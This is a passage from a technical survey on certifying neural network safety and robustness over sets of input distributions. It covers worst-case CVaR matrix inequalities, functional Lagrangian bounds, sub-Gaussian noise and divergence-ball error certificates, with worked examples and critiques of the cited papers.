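$$\sup_{Q\in U}\mathrm{CVaR}^Q_\varepsilon[L]=\inf_\beta\Big\{\beta+\tfrac1\varepsilon\sup_{Q\in U}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\max(L-\beta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

*Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance* (Kishida, 2022) cites a saddle point theorem to swap the supremum and the infimum. A certificate does not depend on that theorem, because the infimum of the supremum is always at least as large as the supremum of the infimum. The theorem shows that the two are equal, so the swap does not loosen the bound.

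If the loss is the input itself, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Scarf's formula from the previous section gives the inner supremum. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best threshold is $\beta=4/3$, where the formula gives 1/6, so the worst-case CVaR is $4/3+10\times1/6=3$. An input that equals 3 with probability 10% and −1/3 otherwise attains this value. The result agrees with the general margin of $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations that Kuhn and colleagues prove. The table compares this general margin with the Gaussian margin, both in standard deviations above the mean.

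| Risk level $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case tail mean | Gaussian tail mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.7 |

For a quadratic loss, the worst-case CVaR is the value of another semidefinite programme. The programme minimises $\beta+\mathbb{E}[N(X)]/\varepsilon$ over thresholds $\beta$ and quadratic functions $N$ that lie on or above both 0 and $L-\beta$ at every input. Because $N$ is quadratic, its expectation depends only on the mean and covariance. When $L=\lVert Ax\rVert^2$ and the inputs have mean zero, the worst-case CVaR is the average loss divided by $\varepsilon$. Under the worst distribution, the input is 0 except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, which account for the entire loss.

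### The matrix inequality with a tail condition

Kishida, in the 2025 paper on worst-case CVaR, keeps the matrix inequality of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas but no longer confines the input to a region. The user instead chooses a quadratic function of the input, $a(x)$, whose worst-case CVaR is at most zero:

$$a(x)=-\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\!P\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sup_{Q\in U}\mathrm{CVaR}^Q_\varepsilon[a(X)]\le0.$$

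The matrix $P$ takes the place of the ellipsoid in $M_{\rm in}$. A second matrix $S$ describes the safety requirement through

$$s(x)=\begin{pmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\!S\begin{pmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is at most zero when the output is safe. Kishida's Theorem 3.1 states that if $M_{\rm in}+M_{\rm mid}+M_{\rm out}\preceq0$ for some valid prices, then the worst-case CVaR of $s(X)$ is also at most zero.

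To prove it, take any input $x$, run the network on it and form the vector $v$. The matrix inequality gives

$$-a(x)+v^\top M_{\rm mid}v+s(x)\le0.$$

The middle term is non-negative because $v$ holds the outputs of real neurons, so $s(x)\le a(x)$ for every $x$. CVaR is monotone, meaning that if one loss never exceeds another, the average of its worst outcomes doesn't either. The worst-case CVaR of $s(X)$ is therefore no larger than that of $a(X)$, which is at most zero. Only this last step involves distributions, so the amount of computation is the same as before.

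A single neuron $y=\max(x,0)$ shows all the pieces. Let $x$ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let $\varepsilon=0.1$, and require the output's tail mean to be at most 3, so that $s(x)=y-3$. Choose $a(x)=(x+3)^2/12-3$. Since $y^2=xy$,

$$a(x)-s(x)=\frac{(x+3)^2}{12}-y=\frac{(x+3-2y)^2}{12}\ge0.$$

The remaining step is to check the tail of $(x+3)^2/12$. Take $\beta=4/3$ and $N(x)=\tfrac{3}{20}(x+\tfrac13)^2$. The function $N$ is never negative and exceeds $(x+3)^2/12-\beta$ by $(x-3)^2/15$. Its expectation is 1/6, so the worst-case CVaR of $(x+3)^2/12$ is at most $4/3+10/6=3$. The worst-case CVaR of $a(X)$ is therefore at most zero. The certificate is tight because the distribution on 3 and −1/3 gives the output a tail mean of exactly 3.

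The method can be loose even with two neurons. The previous section bounded the expected sum of $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(x-1,0)$ by 0.707, by adding the worst case for each term. The true worst case for the sum is 0.618, which occurs when $x$ equals 1.618 with probability 27.6% and −0.618 otherwise. The best bound from the matrix inequality is still 0.707, even with the condition that links the two neurons. The inequality uses the same multipliers for every input, so it enforces the neuron conditions only on average. It therefore cannot exclude the linear functions $(x+1)/2$ and $(x+0.414)/2$, which satisfy all the conditions on average even though no ReLU neuron computes either of them. Their expected sum is 0.707.

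### A controller and a digit classifier

Kishida's first experiment concerns a system with a two-dimensional state $x$, which moves at each time step to

$$x^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}f(x).$$

The controller $f$ has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, and approximates the stabilising rule $-x_1+2x_2$. The state has mean 0 and a variance of 1/4 in each coordinate. The average of $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is therefore 1/2, and its worst-case CVaR is $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 5 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. A semidefinite programme computes the smallest ellipsoid it can certify for the next state from this value. Kishida computed these ellipsoids for risk levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and plotted samples from uniform, normal and Student's t distributions against them.

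The ellipsoids were identical to those from the 2019 confidence method with $p=1-\varepsilon$. Kishida proves that the two input conditions coincide for mean-zero inputs if the ellipsoid's shape is fixed, because both scale it by $n/\varepsilon$. Kishida's guarantee is still stronger. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the confidence method guarantees that the next state lies inside the ellipsoid at least 90% of the time. Kishida's theorem implies this and also guarantees that the worst tenth of cases have an average size of at most 1, where size is measured by a quadratic that equals 1 on the ellipsoid's boundary. Single states may still lie outside, as some samples from the t distribution did.

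The experiment covers one time step, but the theorem's conclusion has the same form as its input condition, so the ellipsoid for one step could serve as the starting point for the next. Fazlyab and colleagues had already chained bounded regions in this way over four steps, for a controller with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. *Reach-SDP* (2020) extended the semidefinite approach to linear systems that vary over time.

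The second experiment uses 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and a classifier with 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and a test accuracy of 98%. Kishida searched for a $P$ that satisfies the matrix inequality, then checked whether it meets the tail condition at $\varepsilon=0.2$ for the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6. The paper does not give the result of this check. It instead reports simulations with inputs from six families of distributions that have this mean and covariance. The margin in the table is the score for 6 minus the highest score for any other digit.

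| Input distribution | Mean margin | Standard deviation of margin | Classified as 6 | Mean of the worst 20% of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.1 | 1.1 | 100% | 6.45 |
| Normal | 7.1 | 1.9 | 100% | 4.28 |
| Power law | 7.6 | 2.8 | 97.3% | 3.94 |
| Lognormal | 7.4 | 2.4 | 98.6% | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 7.3 | 2.3 | 98.5% | 3.83 |
| Student's t | 5.8 | 4.3 | 94.3% | −0.09 |

The standard deviation of the margin varies almost fourfold across the six input distributions, even though they have the same mean and covariance. Under the t distribution, the average margin over the worst 20% of cases is just below zero. If its moments match as intended, the t distribution belongs to the ambiguity set, so no sound method can certify that this average is positive across the set. However, the paper does not state the number of samples, and a value this close to zero could be due to sampling error.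 A weaker certificate, that the classifier mislabels at most 20% of inputs, is still possible, since it mislabeled only 5.7% of inputs from the t distribution.

The experiment does not supply that certificate either, because the printed safety conditions do not describe correct classification. One requires the correct digit's score to be below the others, which looks like a sign error. More seriously, the condition involving the matrix $S$ requires a weighted sum of products of score differences, such as $(f_6-f_1)(f_6-f_2)$, to be at most zero, but all these products are positive for a correctly classified image. Reversing the sign would not help, because they are also positive when 6 has the lowest score.

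Fazlyab and colleagues use products of this kind to describe input regions, and write a separate linear condition for each output limit. The same approach would work here with nine matrix inequalities, one for each wrong digit $i$, where $s_i(x)=f_i(x)-f_6(x)$. If all nine use the same $P$, every $s_i(x)$ lies below the same function $a(x)$, and so does the largest of them. The classifier then mislabels at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs under every distribution in the moment set.

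### Inputs without bounds

The proof of Theorem 3.1 requires the neuron conditions to hold at every input that can occur, and a moment set allows inputs arbitrarily far from the mean. This rules out a standard way of tightening the bounds, in which the verifier computes a range for each neuron's input and replaces the ReLU with $y=z$ if the range is entirely positive, or with $y=0$ if it is entirely negative. This replacement is sound inside a confidence ellipsoid, which is bounded, because the method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas already counts everything outside the ellipsoid as a possible failure. Over a moment set, it can produce false certificates. For example, suppose a neuron's input has mean −2 and standard deviation 1. A verifier that assumes the input stays within two standard deviations of the mean, between −4 and 0, would compute an expected output of zero, but the previous section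 showed that it can be as high as 0.118.

Kishida's ambiguity set does not restrict where the inputs lie. For ReLU networks, the paper's appendix uses only conditions that hold for all real numbers, so the theorem is sound in that form. But the main text also recommends refining the bounds on each neuron and using local constraints for smooth activations such as tanh. It does not mention that both require inputs to always stay within a known region, which a moment set does not guarantee.

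Assuming bounded inputs is natural for images, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Restricting the moment set to distributions with bounded inputs makes the local conditions valid and removes the most extreme distributions. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* combines information in this way to train a network that predicts credit defaults. The numerical features lie in a box and satisfy mean and covariance conditions, and a total variation ball covers the categorical features. With 6,000 records, using both sets roughly halved the suboptimality of training compared with either set alone. The experiment does not certify the trained network.

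If the inputs are unbounded, we can still use local conditions inside a confidence ellipsoid and count every input outside it as a failure. This bounds the failure probability but not the tail mean, because a rare input outside the ellipsoid may cause an arbitrarily large loss.

Other work from 2026 improves parts of the method without certifying networks over moment sets. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) derive tighter quadratic inequalities for tanh on a bounded interval. They fit inequalities to sample points, then prove each one over the whole interval by writing it as a combination of squares and conditions known to hold there. For ReLU networks, they use dependencies between neurons and tighter ranges for each neuron. *(DNN)^2* (2026) develops another convex relaxation for ReLU networks, which also assumes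 a bounded input region. Kishida's method could use the new tanh inequalities only with a matching limit on the inputs.

All the certificates above also treat the mean and covariance as exact. *DiSKO* (2026), a method for steering the distribution of a nonlinear system's state, uses a larger set of all distributions whose mean and covariance lie within a given distance of the estimates. It gives a tractable formula for the worst-case CVaR over this set. For a single input with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the distance is the Euclidean distance between pairs $(m,s)$, and a radius of $\rho$ raises the worst-case CVaR by $\rho/\sqrt\varepsilon$. A radius of 0.1 standard deviations therefore adds about 0.3 standard deviations to the bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and one standard deviation at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

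## How can a network be certified layer by layer over a set of input distributions?

The matrix inequalities of the previous section cover all the neurons at once and describe the inputs by their mean and covariance. Berrada and colleagues' functional Lagrangian method needs only one calculation per layer and can also use other facts about the inputs, such as their range or how quickly large values become rare.

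The network takes an input $x_0$, layer $k$ computes the activations $x_{k+1}=F_k(x_k)$, and the output is $x_K$. The loss is $c(x_K)$, and $U$ is the ambiguity set, as before.

The method treats the distribution of the activations at each layer, $p_k$, as an unknown. The first, $p_0$, must belong to $U$, and each later one must be the distribution that the preceding layer produces. These constraints between layers are linear in the distributions, so we can give them Lagrange multipliers, as we do for the moment conditions in the generalised moment problem. Two distributions are equal only if they give the same probability to every possible activation vector $y$, so each constraint needs a multiplier for every $y$. These multipliers form a function, $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$, which Berrada and colleagues call a functional multiplier.

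### One maximisation per layer

Whatever price functions we choose, every real run of the network satisfies

$$c(x_K)=\lambda_1(x_1)+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x_k))-\lambda_k(x_k)\big]+\big[c(x_K)-\lambda_K(x_K)\big],$$

because each price function appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Now let $\mathcal X_k$ be a box that contains all possible activations of layer $k$. Verifiers compute such boxes by passing the range of the inputs through the network, a technique called bound propagation. If we take expectations and replace each bracket with its maximum over the box, the right-hand side can only rise:

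$$\sup_{Q\in U}\mathbb{E}_Q[c(x_K)]\ \le\ \sup_{Q\in U}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\lambda_1(F_0(X))\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{x\in\mathcal X_k}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x))-\lambda_k(x)\big]+\max_{x\in\mathcal X_K}\big[c(x)-\lambda_K(x)\big].$$

This proves the first half of Theorem 1 in the paper: every choice of price functions gives a sound bound.

Each maximum on the right is over a single activation vector rather than a distribution and involves only one layer, so a computer can solve them in parallel. The ambiguity set appears only in the first term, so the choice of $\lambda_1$ determines what information about the input distribution the certificate can use. If the first layer is affine, a linear $\lambda_1$ uses only the mean, and a quadratic one uses the mean and covariance.

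The bound is also an instance of the dual argument from section 2. The maxima add up to a constant, and this constant plus $\lambda_1(F_0(x))$ is a function of the input that never falls below the network's loss. But we no longer have to check that function against the whole network at once.

Berrada and colleagues give the Lagrange multiplier functions adjustable coefficients and tune them by gradient descent to lower the bound. Approximate maxima are enough during this search, but the final evaluation must use exact maxima or proven upper bounds on them.

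### Three price functions for one neuron

Suppose that $X$ lies between −1 and 1 and has mean 0 and variance 0.25, and that we want to bound the expected output of the neuron $\max(X,0)$. With a single price function $\lambda$, the bound is

$$\max_{-1\le x\le 1}\big[\max(x,0)-\lambda(x)\big]+\sup_{Q\in U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\lambda(X)].$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ uses only the range of the input and gives a bound of 1.

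A linear multiplier $\lambda(x)=\theta x$ has expectation zero because $x$ has mean zero. The bracket equals $\theta$ at −1, 0 at 0 and $1-\theta$ at 1, and is linear in between. The best choice is $\theta=\tfrac12$, which gives a bound of 0.5.

Take the quadratic $\lambda(x)=\tfrac12(x+\tfrac12)^2$, which is Scarf's parabola for this mean and variance. It touches the neuron's output from above, so the maximum in the first term is 0. Its expectation is 0.25, so the bound is 0.25. The bound is still tight because Scarf's worst case, an input that equals $-\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac12$ with equal probability, stays between −1 and 1.

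The two looser bounds are also tight, but for larger ambiguity sets. If we know only the range, $X$ could always be 1. If we also know the mean, $X$ could be −1 or 1 with equal probability, which gives an expected output of 0.5. Knowing the variance rules out both distributions, but a linear price function cannot use the variance.

In this example, the first two bounds depend on how tight the boxes are. If bound propagation could prove only that the neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, these bounds would double to 2 and 1. The quadratic bound would stay at 0.25, because the parabola lies on or above the neuron's output everywhere.

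### The exact prices contain the whole network

The second half of Theorem 1 gives price functions for which the bound is tight. Start at the output with $\lambda_K=c$ and work backwards:

$$\lambda_k(x)=\lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x)).$$

Then $\lambda_k(x)$ is the loss that the rest of the network produces from activations $x$. All the brackets are zero, so only the first term remains, and it equals the worst-case risk we started with. The theorem guarantees that some choice of the functions $\lambda_k$ makes the bound tight, but using this choice would mean solving the original problem. Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so Berrada and colleagues do not expect to solve that problem efficiently in general.

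Simpler functions can also be tight. In the one-neuron example, the exact price function is $\max(x,0)$, but the parabola gives the same bound.

Linear Lagrange multiplier functions need the least computation. For a ReLU layer, they split each intermediate maximisation into one small problem per neuron, which can be solved by comparing the objective's values at zero and at the two ends of the neuron's range. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) had already used linear multipliers in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* to verify networks over sets of single inputs. Their method can stop at any time with a valid bound. Berrada and colleagues prove that linear multiplier functions reproduce this method when the network is deterministic and the output requirement is linear.

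Quadratic price functions can capture relationships between neurons. Consider again the sum of $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(x-1,0)$ for an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The matrix inequality gave at best 0.707, compared with a true worst case of 0.618. Let $u=x$ and $v=x-1$ be the inputs of the two neurons, and choose

$$\lambda(u,v)=0.447\,(u+0.618)^2+25\,(v-u+1)^2 .$$

When the network runs on an actual input, $v-u+1=0$, so the second term vanishes and the expectation is 0.618. The maximisation is over all pairs $(u,v)$, including pairs that no input produces. The second term penalises those pairs heavily enough to keep the maximum at or below 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.628. Larger coefficients bring the bound as close to 0.618 as we like.

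We could compute the maximum by hand for two neurons, but with thousands it is a large non-convex problem. Berrada and colleagues show that if a semidefinite relaxation replaces each maximum, the best bound equals that of an earlier semidefinite method for the whole network. A richer multiplier function is therefore useful only if we can also bound the resulting maximum tightly.

### Exponential prices for light-tailed noise

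A mean and covariance allow rare but enormous inputs, and these produced the very large safety margins in section 2. Sensor noise often has much lighter tails. A random variable $\omega$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{t\omega}]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\qquad\text{for every real number }t.$$

A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this condition with equality. The condition forces the mean to be zero and the variance to be at most $\sigma^2$. It also restricts the higher moments, since the series for $e^{t\omega}$ contains every power of $\omega$. An exponential Lagrange multiplier function can use those restrictions, unlike a linear or quadratic one.

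Take the neuron from section 2 whose input has mean −3 and standard deviation 1. Its worst-case expected output was 0.081, and a Gaussian input gave 0.0004. Suppose now that the input is $-3+\omega$, where $\omega$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1. For any $\gamma>0$, the function $e^{\gamma x-1}/\gamma$ lies on or above $\max(x,0)$, because $e^{u-1}\ge u$ for every $u$. Its expectation is at most

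$$\frac1\gamma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{2}-3\gamma-1\right),$$

which is 0.0013 at $\gamma=3.3$. This is about 60 times smaller than the bound from the mean and variance, and about three times the Gaussian value.

With the same approach, the probability of exceeding the mean by $k\sigma$ is at most $e^{-k^2/2}$. A failure probability of 0.1% then requires a margin of 3.7$\sigma$, compared with 31.6$\sigma$ when the bound uses only the mean and variance. For one in a billion, the margin is 6.4$\sigma$. These smaller margins depend on an assumption about events that a test set will rarely contain.

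For a whole network, Berrada and colleagues use the linear-exponential price function

$$\lambda_1(x)=\alpha^\top x+\exp(\gamma^\top x+\kappa)$$

after the first layer and linear ones after that. Let the input be a fixed image $\mu$ plus noise, and let the first layer compute $Wx_0+b$. If the noise in each coordinate is sub-Gaussian and independent of the rest, then

$$\sup_{Q\in U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\lambda_1(WX+b)]\le\alpha^\top(W\mu+b)+\exp\!\Big(\gamma^\top(W\mu+b)+\kappa+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W^\top\gamma\rVert^2\Big).$$

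The exponent printed in the paper omits $\gamma^\top W\mu$, apparently by mistake. Without this term, the result can be too low to be a valid bound.

Independence is a strong assumption. If 784 pixels each carry noise of at most 0.04, their sum can be as large as 31.4. If the noise is independent with mean zero, the sum is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1.12, so a sum near 31.4 is extremely unlikely. Independent noise may describe a camera's electronics, but not a change in lighting, which moves all the pixels together.

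The exponential also complicates the next layer's maximisation because it depends on all the neurons at once, so the problem no longer splits into one per neuron. Berrada and colleagues restore the split by replacing the exponential with one of its tangents. An exponential is never below its tangents and enters this maximisation with a minus sign, so the replacement cannot lower the maximum, and the bound stays sound.

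But this step loses the advantage of the exponential, a drawback the paper does not discuss. The tangent is linear in the activations, while the price function in the input term remains exponential, and its expectation is at least as large as the tangent's. Using the tangent in both places would therefore lower the total or leave it unchanged. So for every linear-exponential price function, there is a linear one that gives a bound at least as good as the one from this calculation. The exponential can help only if the maximisation is more exact, as it was for the single neuron.

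### A test on unfamiliar images

Berrada and colleagues tested these price functions on a network that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. Its two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 neurons contain 9,972 neurons in all, and they are followed by ten output scores. The softmax function turns these scores into confidences that add up to 1. They trained the network with a method that aims to reduce overconfidence far from the training data.

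The test uses the case from section 1, an unfamiliar image plus random noise. Here the unfamiliar images show something other than a digit, and the certificate bounds the expected confidence in each label. The certificate covers noise around individual images but not a change in the population they come from.

The noise in each pixel lies between −0.04 and 0.04 and is sub-Gaussian with parameter 0.1. Given the range, the second condition only requires the noise to have mean zero, because by Hoeffding's lemma any mean-zero noise in this range is already sub-Gaussian with parameter 0.04. The proof's only other assumption about the noise is that it is independent across pixels.

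The last layer requires maximizing a softmax confidence minus a linear function over a box of possible scores. At the maximum, each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly between them. The algorithm finds the exact maximum by checking every combination of these cases, of which there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, for ten labels.

They report the results as an area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen digit receives a higher top confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar image. The guaranteed AUC uses the certified upper bound as the confidence for each unfamiliar image.

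| Price functions | Information about the noise | Guaranteed AUC | Total run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bound propagation) | Range | 5.4% | 228 |
| Linear | Range and mean | 5.6% | 890 |
| Linear-exponential | Range, mean, sub-Gaussian tails and independence | 23.2% | 988 |

Berrada and colleagues conclude that accounting for the noise distribution is valuable. But even the best guaranteed AUC is well below the 50% that a detector would achieve by guessing. The true AUC may be much higher, but they report no attack result for this test, so we can't tell how loose the guarantee is.

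It is also unclear where the improvement comes from. By the tangent argument above, the best linear price functions should achieve at least 23.2%. The search for them may have stopped too early, or the software may bound the middle maximisation more tightly than the paper describes. The software may also omit the term missing from the printed formula, in which case 23.2% might not be a valid guarantee. Inspecting the published code could settle the question.

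The paper's larger tests use networks with random weights, which the method handles by averaging $\lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x))$ over the weights of layer $k$. In the largest test, the network classifies CIFAR-10 images and randomly switches off some neurons. Linear price functions raised its guaranteed AUC from 0% to 29.5%, while attacks reduced the AUC only to 67.4%. The input in these tests may be any single image within a small distance of a given one, so the results show that the method can handle larger networks but don't show how it performs on sets of noisy inputs.

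### Bounded activations and later methods

Berrada and colleagues note that their guarantees depend heavily on the boxes from bound propagation, and that their method requires every layer's activations to have bounded support, meaning that they always stay within a known range. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so they suggest using boxes that contain the activations with high probability, but these boxes must be large when there are many inputs. If 784 pixels have independent Gaussian noise, the noise stays within three standard deviations on all of them only about 12% of the time.

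Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, criticise the functional Lagrangian for this restriction. They study Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian. To verify such networks, Berrada and colleagues ignored weight values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Adams and colleagues calculate that, in a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, the remaining range covers only 0.1% of the weight distribution. Each weight has a 99.7% chance of falling within its range, but the network has thousands of weights and they rarely all do.

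Their own method uses the same backward recursion as the tight price functions in Theorem 1. Starting from the last layer, it averages over the random weights of one layer at a time. The exact functions are too complicated, so it bounds each one above and below with piecewise linear functions. Separate bounds for the tails allow the weights to be unbounded.

In one regression test on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the recursion of Adams and colleagues certified upper and lower limits on the average output that differed by 0.376. The functional Lagrangian gave a difference of 92.1, even though it ignored weights beyond three standard deviations. It certified slightly larger perturbations for convolutional networks, but again ignored those weights. Both methods certified the networks for each individual input in a region. Adams and colleagues do not consider a set of input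 distributions, and their recursion has nothing to average over when the network's weights are fixed.

Another approach divides the input space instead of the network. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) bounds the probability that a network's output is unsafe under one known input distribution. The algorithm divides the inputs into boxes and uses bound propagation to prove some boxes entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. It then splits the undecided boxes and repeats. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

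The algorithm is sound and, under mild conditions, eventually reaches an answer. On an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. It cannot be fast on every network, because the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even for uniformly distributed inputs.

A box that is entirely safe remains safe under every input distribution. So the same boxes could certify a whole ambiguity set if we could bound the largest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to the unsafe and undecided boxes. Boetius and colleagues consider only one distribution.

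Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) cover sets of input distributions in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*. For each input coordinate, they assume upper and lower limits on the probability that it falls below any given value. They describe the dependence between coordinates separately, because these individual probabilities don't determine it. If two inputs each exceed a threshold 10% of the time, they may exceed it together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. They require only upper and lower limits on the copula, the function that describes this dependence. Unlike the linear-exponential bound, the method can therefore certify a network without assuming independent inputs.

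The method divides the range of each input into intervals. Every combination of intervals forms a cell, and the limits on the copula give lower and upper bounds on its probability. The method then uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of each neuron's input on each cell. At a ReLU, it merges the intervals that might produce an output of zero. It also records which cells led to which intervals, and uses this record to limit how the neurons can depend on one another in the next layer. At the output, it gives sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network meets a linear safety requirement.

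The computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the number of intervals grows after every layer. Ten intervals for each of the 64 inputs of Kishida's digit classifier would give $10^{64}$ cells. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave an implementation to future work and suggest that merging more intervals may be necessary to keep the computation manageable.

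## What does a divergence bound certify without looking inside the network?

The network methods described so far all need the weights, and their computation grows with the number of neurons. For a divergence ball around the reference distribution $P$, we often don't need the weights. If each prediction is either right or wrong, the worst-case error rate depends only on the error rate under $P$, the choice of divergence and the radius.

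### Two outcomes instead of all inputs

Let $p$ be the classifier's error rate under $P$ and $q$ its error rate under another distribution $Q$. Over the inputs that it gets wrong, the ratio of $Q$'s density to $P$'s has an average of $q/p$ when we weight the inputs by $P$. Since $\varphi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality says that the average of $\varphi$ over these ratios is at least $\varphi(q/p)$. The same argument applies to the inputs that it gets right, so

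$$D_\varphi(Q,P)\ \ge\ p\,\varphi\!\left(\frac qp\right)+(1-p)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the divergence after merging all inputs into two outcomes, "wrong" and "right". By the data processing inequality, merging outcomes never raises a divergence. The two sides are equal if $Q$ multiplies the probability of every wrong input by $q/p$ and that of every right input by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Such a $Q$ exists whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The worst-case error rate is therefore exactly the largest $q$ that keeps the right-hand side at or below the radius. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reduction for prediction sets, discussed below.

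The table gives this $q$ for a radius of 0.1. Kullback-Leibler has no simple formula, but a binary search finds the answer immediately.

| Divergence | Worst-case error rate | $p=1\%$ | $p=5\%$ | $p=20\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $p+r$ | 11.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Hellinger, radius $\rho$ | $\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt p+\arccos(1-\rho^2)\big)$ | 5.7% | 12.9% | 32.4% |
| Chi-squared | $p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$ | 4.1% | 11.9% | 32.6% |
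| Kullback-Leibler, $D(Q,P)$ | binary search | 8.1% | 17.3% | 39.5% |

The table does not rank the divergences, because equal radii are not comparable across them. Even the order of the rows changes with $p$, as total variation has the highest worst case at $p=1\%$ and the lowest at $p=20\%$.

Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by following the original procedures. Error rates rose by 50–100%. If a classifier's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the Hellinger distance between the two distributions must be at least 0.068, as in the table in section 1. So even a careful attempt to reproduce a dataset can shift the distribution by a large fraction of a 0.1 radius.

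For losses with more than two values, we can merge all inputs that have the same loss. The worst case then depends only on the distribution of the loss under $P$ and, if the ball admits new inputs, on how large their loss can be. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) shows that the worst reweighting never gives a higher-loss input less weight than a lower-loss one. The exact weights depend on the divergence. For a family of divergences that includes chi-squared, only losses above some threshold affect the worst case, according to *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018). The same paper notes that the Kullback-Leibler worst case is finite only if the loss has a finite exponential moment, which rules out some heavy-tailed losses.

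### A Hellinger bound for any bounded loss

Weber and colleagues derive a certificate for any loss between 0 and a known maximum $M$. It needs only the mean $E$ and variance $V$ of the loss under $P$.

The proof represents the distributions $P$ and $Q$ as vectors $\psi_P$ and $\psi_Q$, the square roots of their densities. The inner product of two functions is the integral of their product. Both vectors have length 1, and their inner product is $1-H^2$, where $H$ is the Hellinger distance. A Hellinger ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ therefore contains every distribution whose vector lies within an angle $\alpha=\arccos(1-\rho^2)$ of $\psi_P$. For $\rho=0.1$, the angle is about 8 degrees.

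Let $u(z)=M-\ell(z)$ be the gap between the loss and its maximum. The Gram matrix of the vectors $\psi_Q$, $\psi_P$ and $u\psi_P$, which is the table of their inner products, has a nonnegative determinant. So the angle between $\psi_Q$ and $u\psi_P$ is at most $\alpha+\beta$, where $\beta$ is the angle between $\psi_P$ and $u\psi_P$. The mean and variance determine $\beta$, because $\tan\beta=\sqrt V/(M-E)$.

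As long as $\alpha+\beta$ is at most 90 degrees, this gives a lower bound on the inner product of $\psi_Q$ and $u\psi_P$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that inner product is at most $\mathbb{E}_Q[u]\,\mathbb{E}_P[u]$. Together, the two inequalities give a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[u]$, which is an upper bound on the expected loss. With $\kappa=\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$, the result is

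$$\sup_{H(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ E+2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\kappa V}+\kappa\left[M-E-\frac{V}{M-E}\right].$$

For a right-or-wrong loss, $M=1$, $E=p$ and $V=p(1-p)$. The angle $\beta$ is then $\arcsin\sqrt p$, and the bound becomes

$$p+2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\kappa p(1-p)}+\kappa(1-2p)=\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt p+\arccos(1-\rho^2)\big).$$

This is the two-outcome value from the table, so the certificate is tight. At $p=5\%$ and $\rho=0.1$, the three terms are 5.0%, 6.1% and 1.8%, which add up to 12.9%.

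For other losses, the bound can be slightly loose because it uses only the mean and variance. For example, if the loss is uniform on $[0,1]$ under $P$, the theorem gives 0.587 at $\rho=0.1$, while solving the worst-case problem with the full distribution of the loss gives 0.581.

The theorem applies only while $\alpha+\beta$ is at most 90 degrees. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026), which uses a Hellinger bound as a baseline for recurrent forecasting networks, criticises such a condition for restricting the bound to small shifts. But the condition does not weaken the theorem of Weber and colleagues, because the bound reaches the trivial bound $M$ at exactly 90 degrees, and $M$ still holds beyond that.

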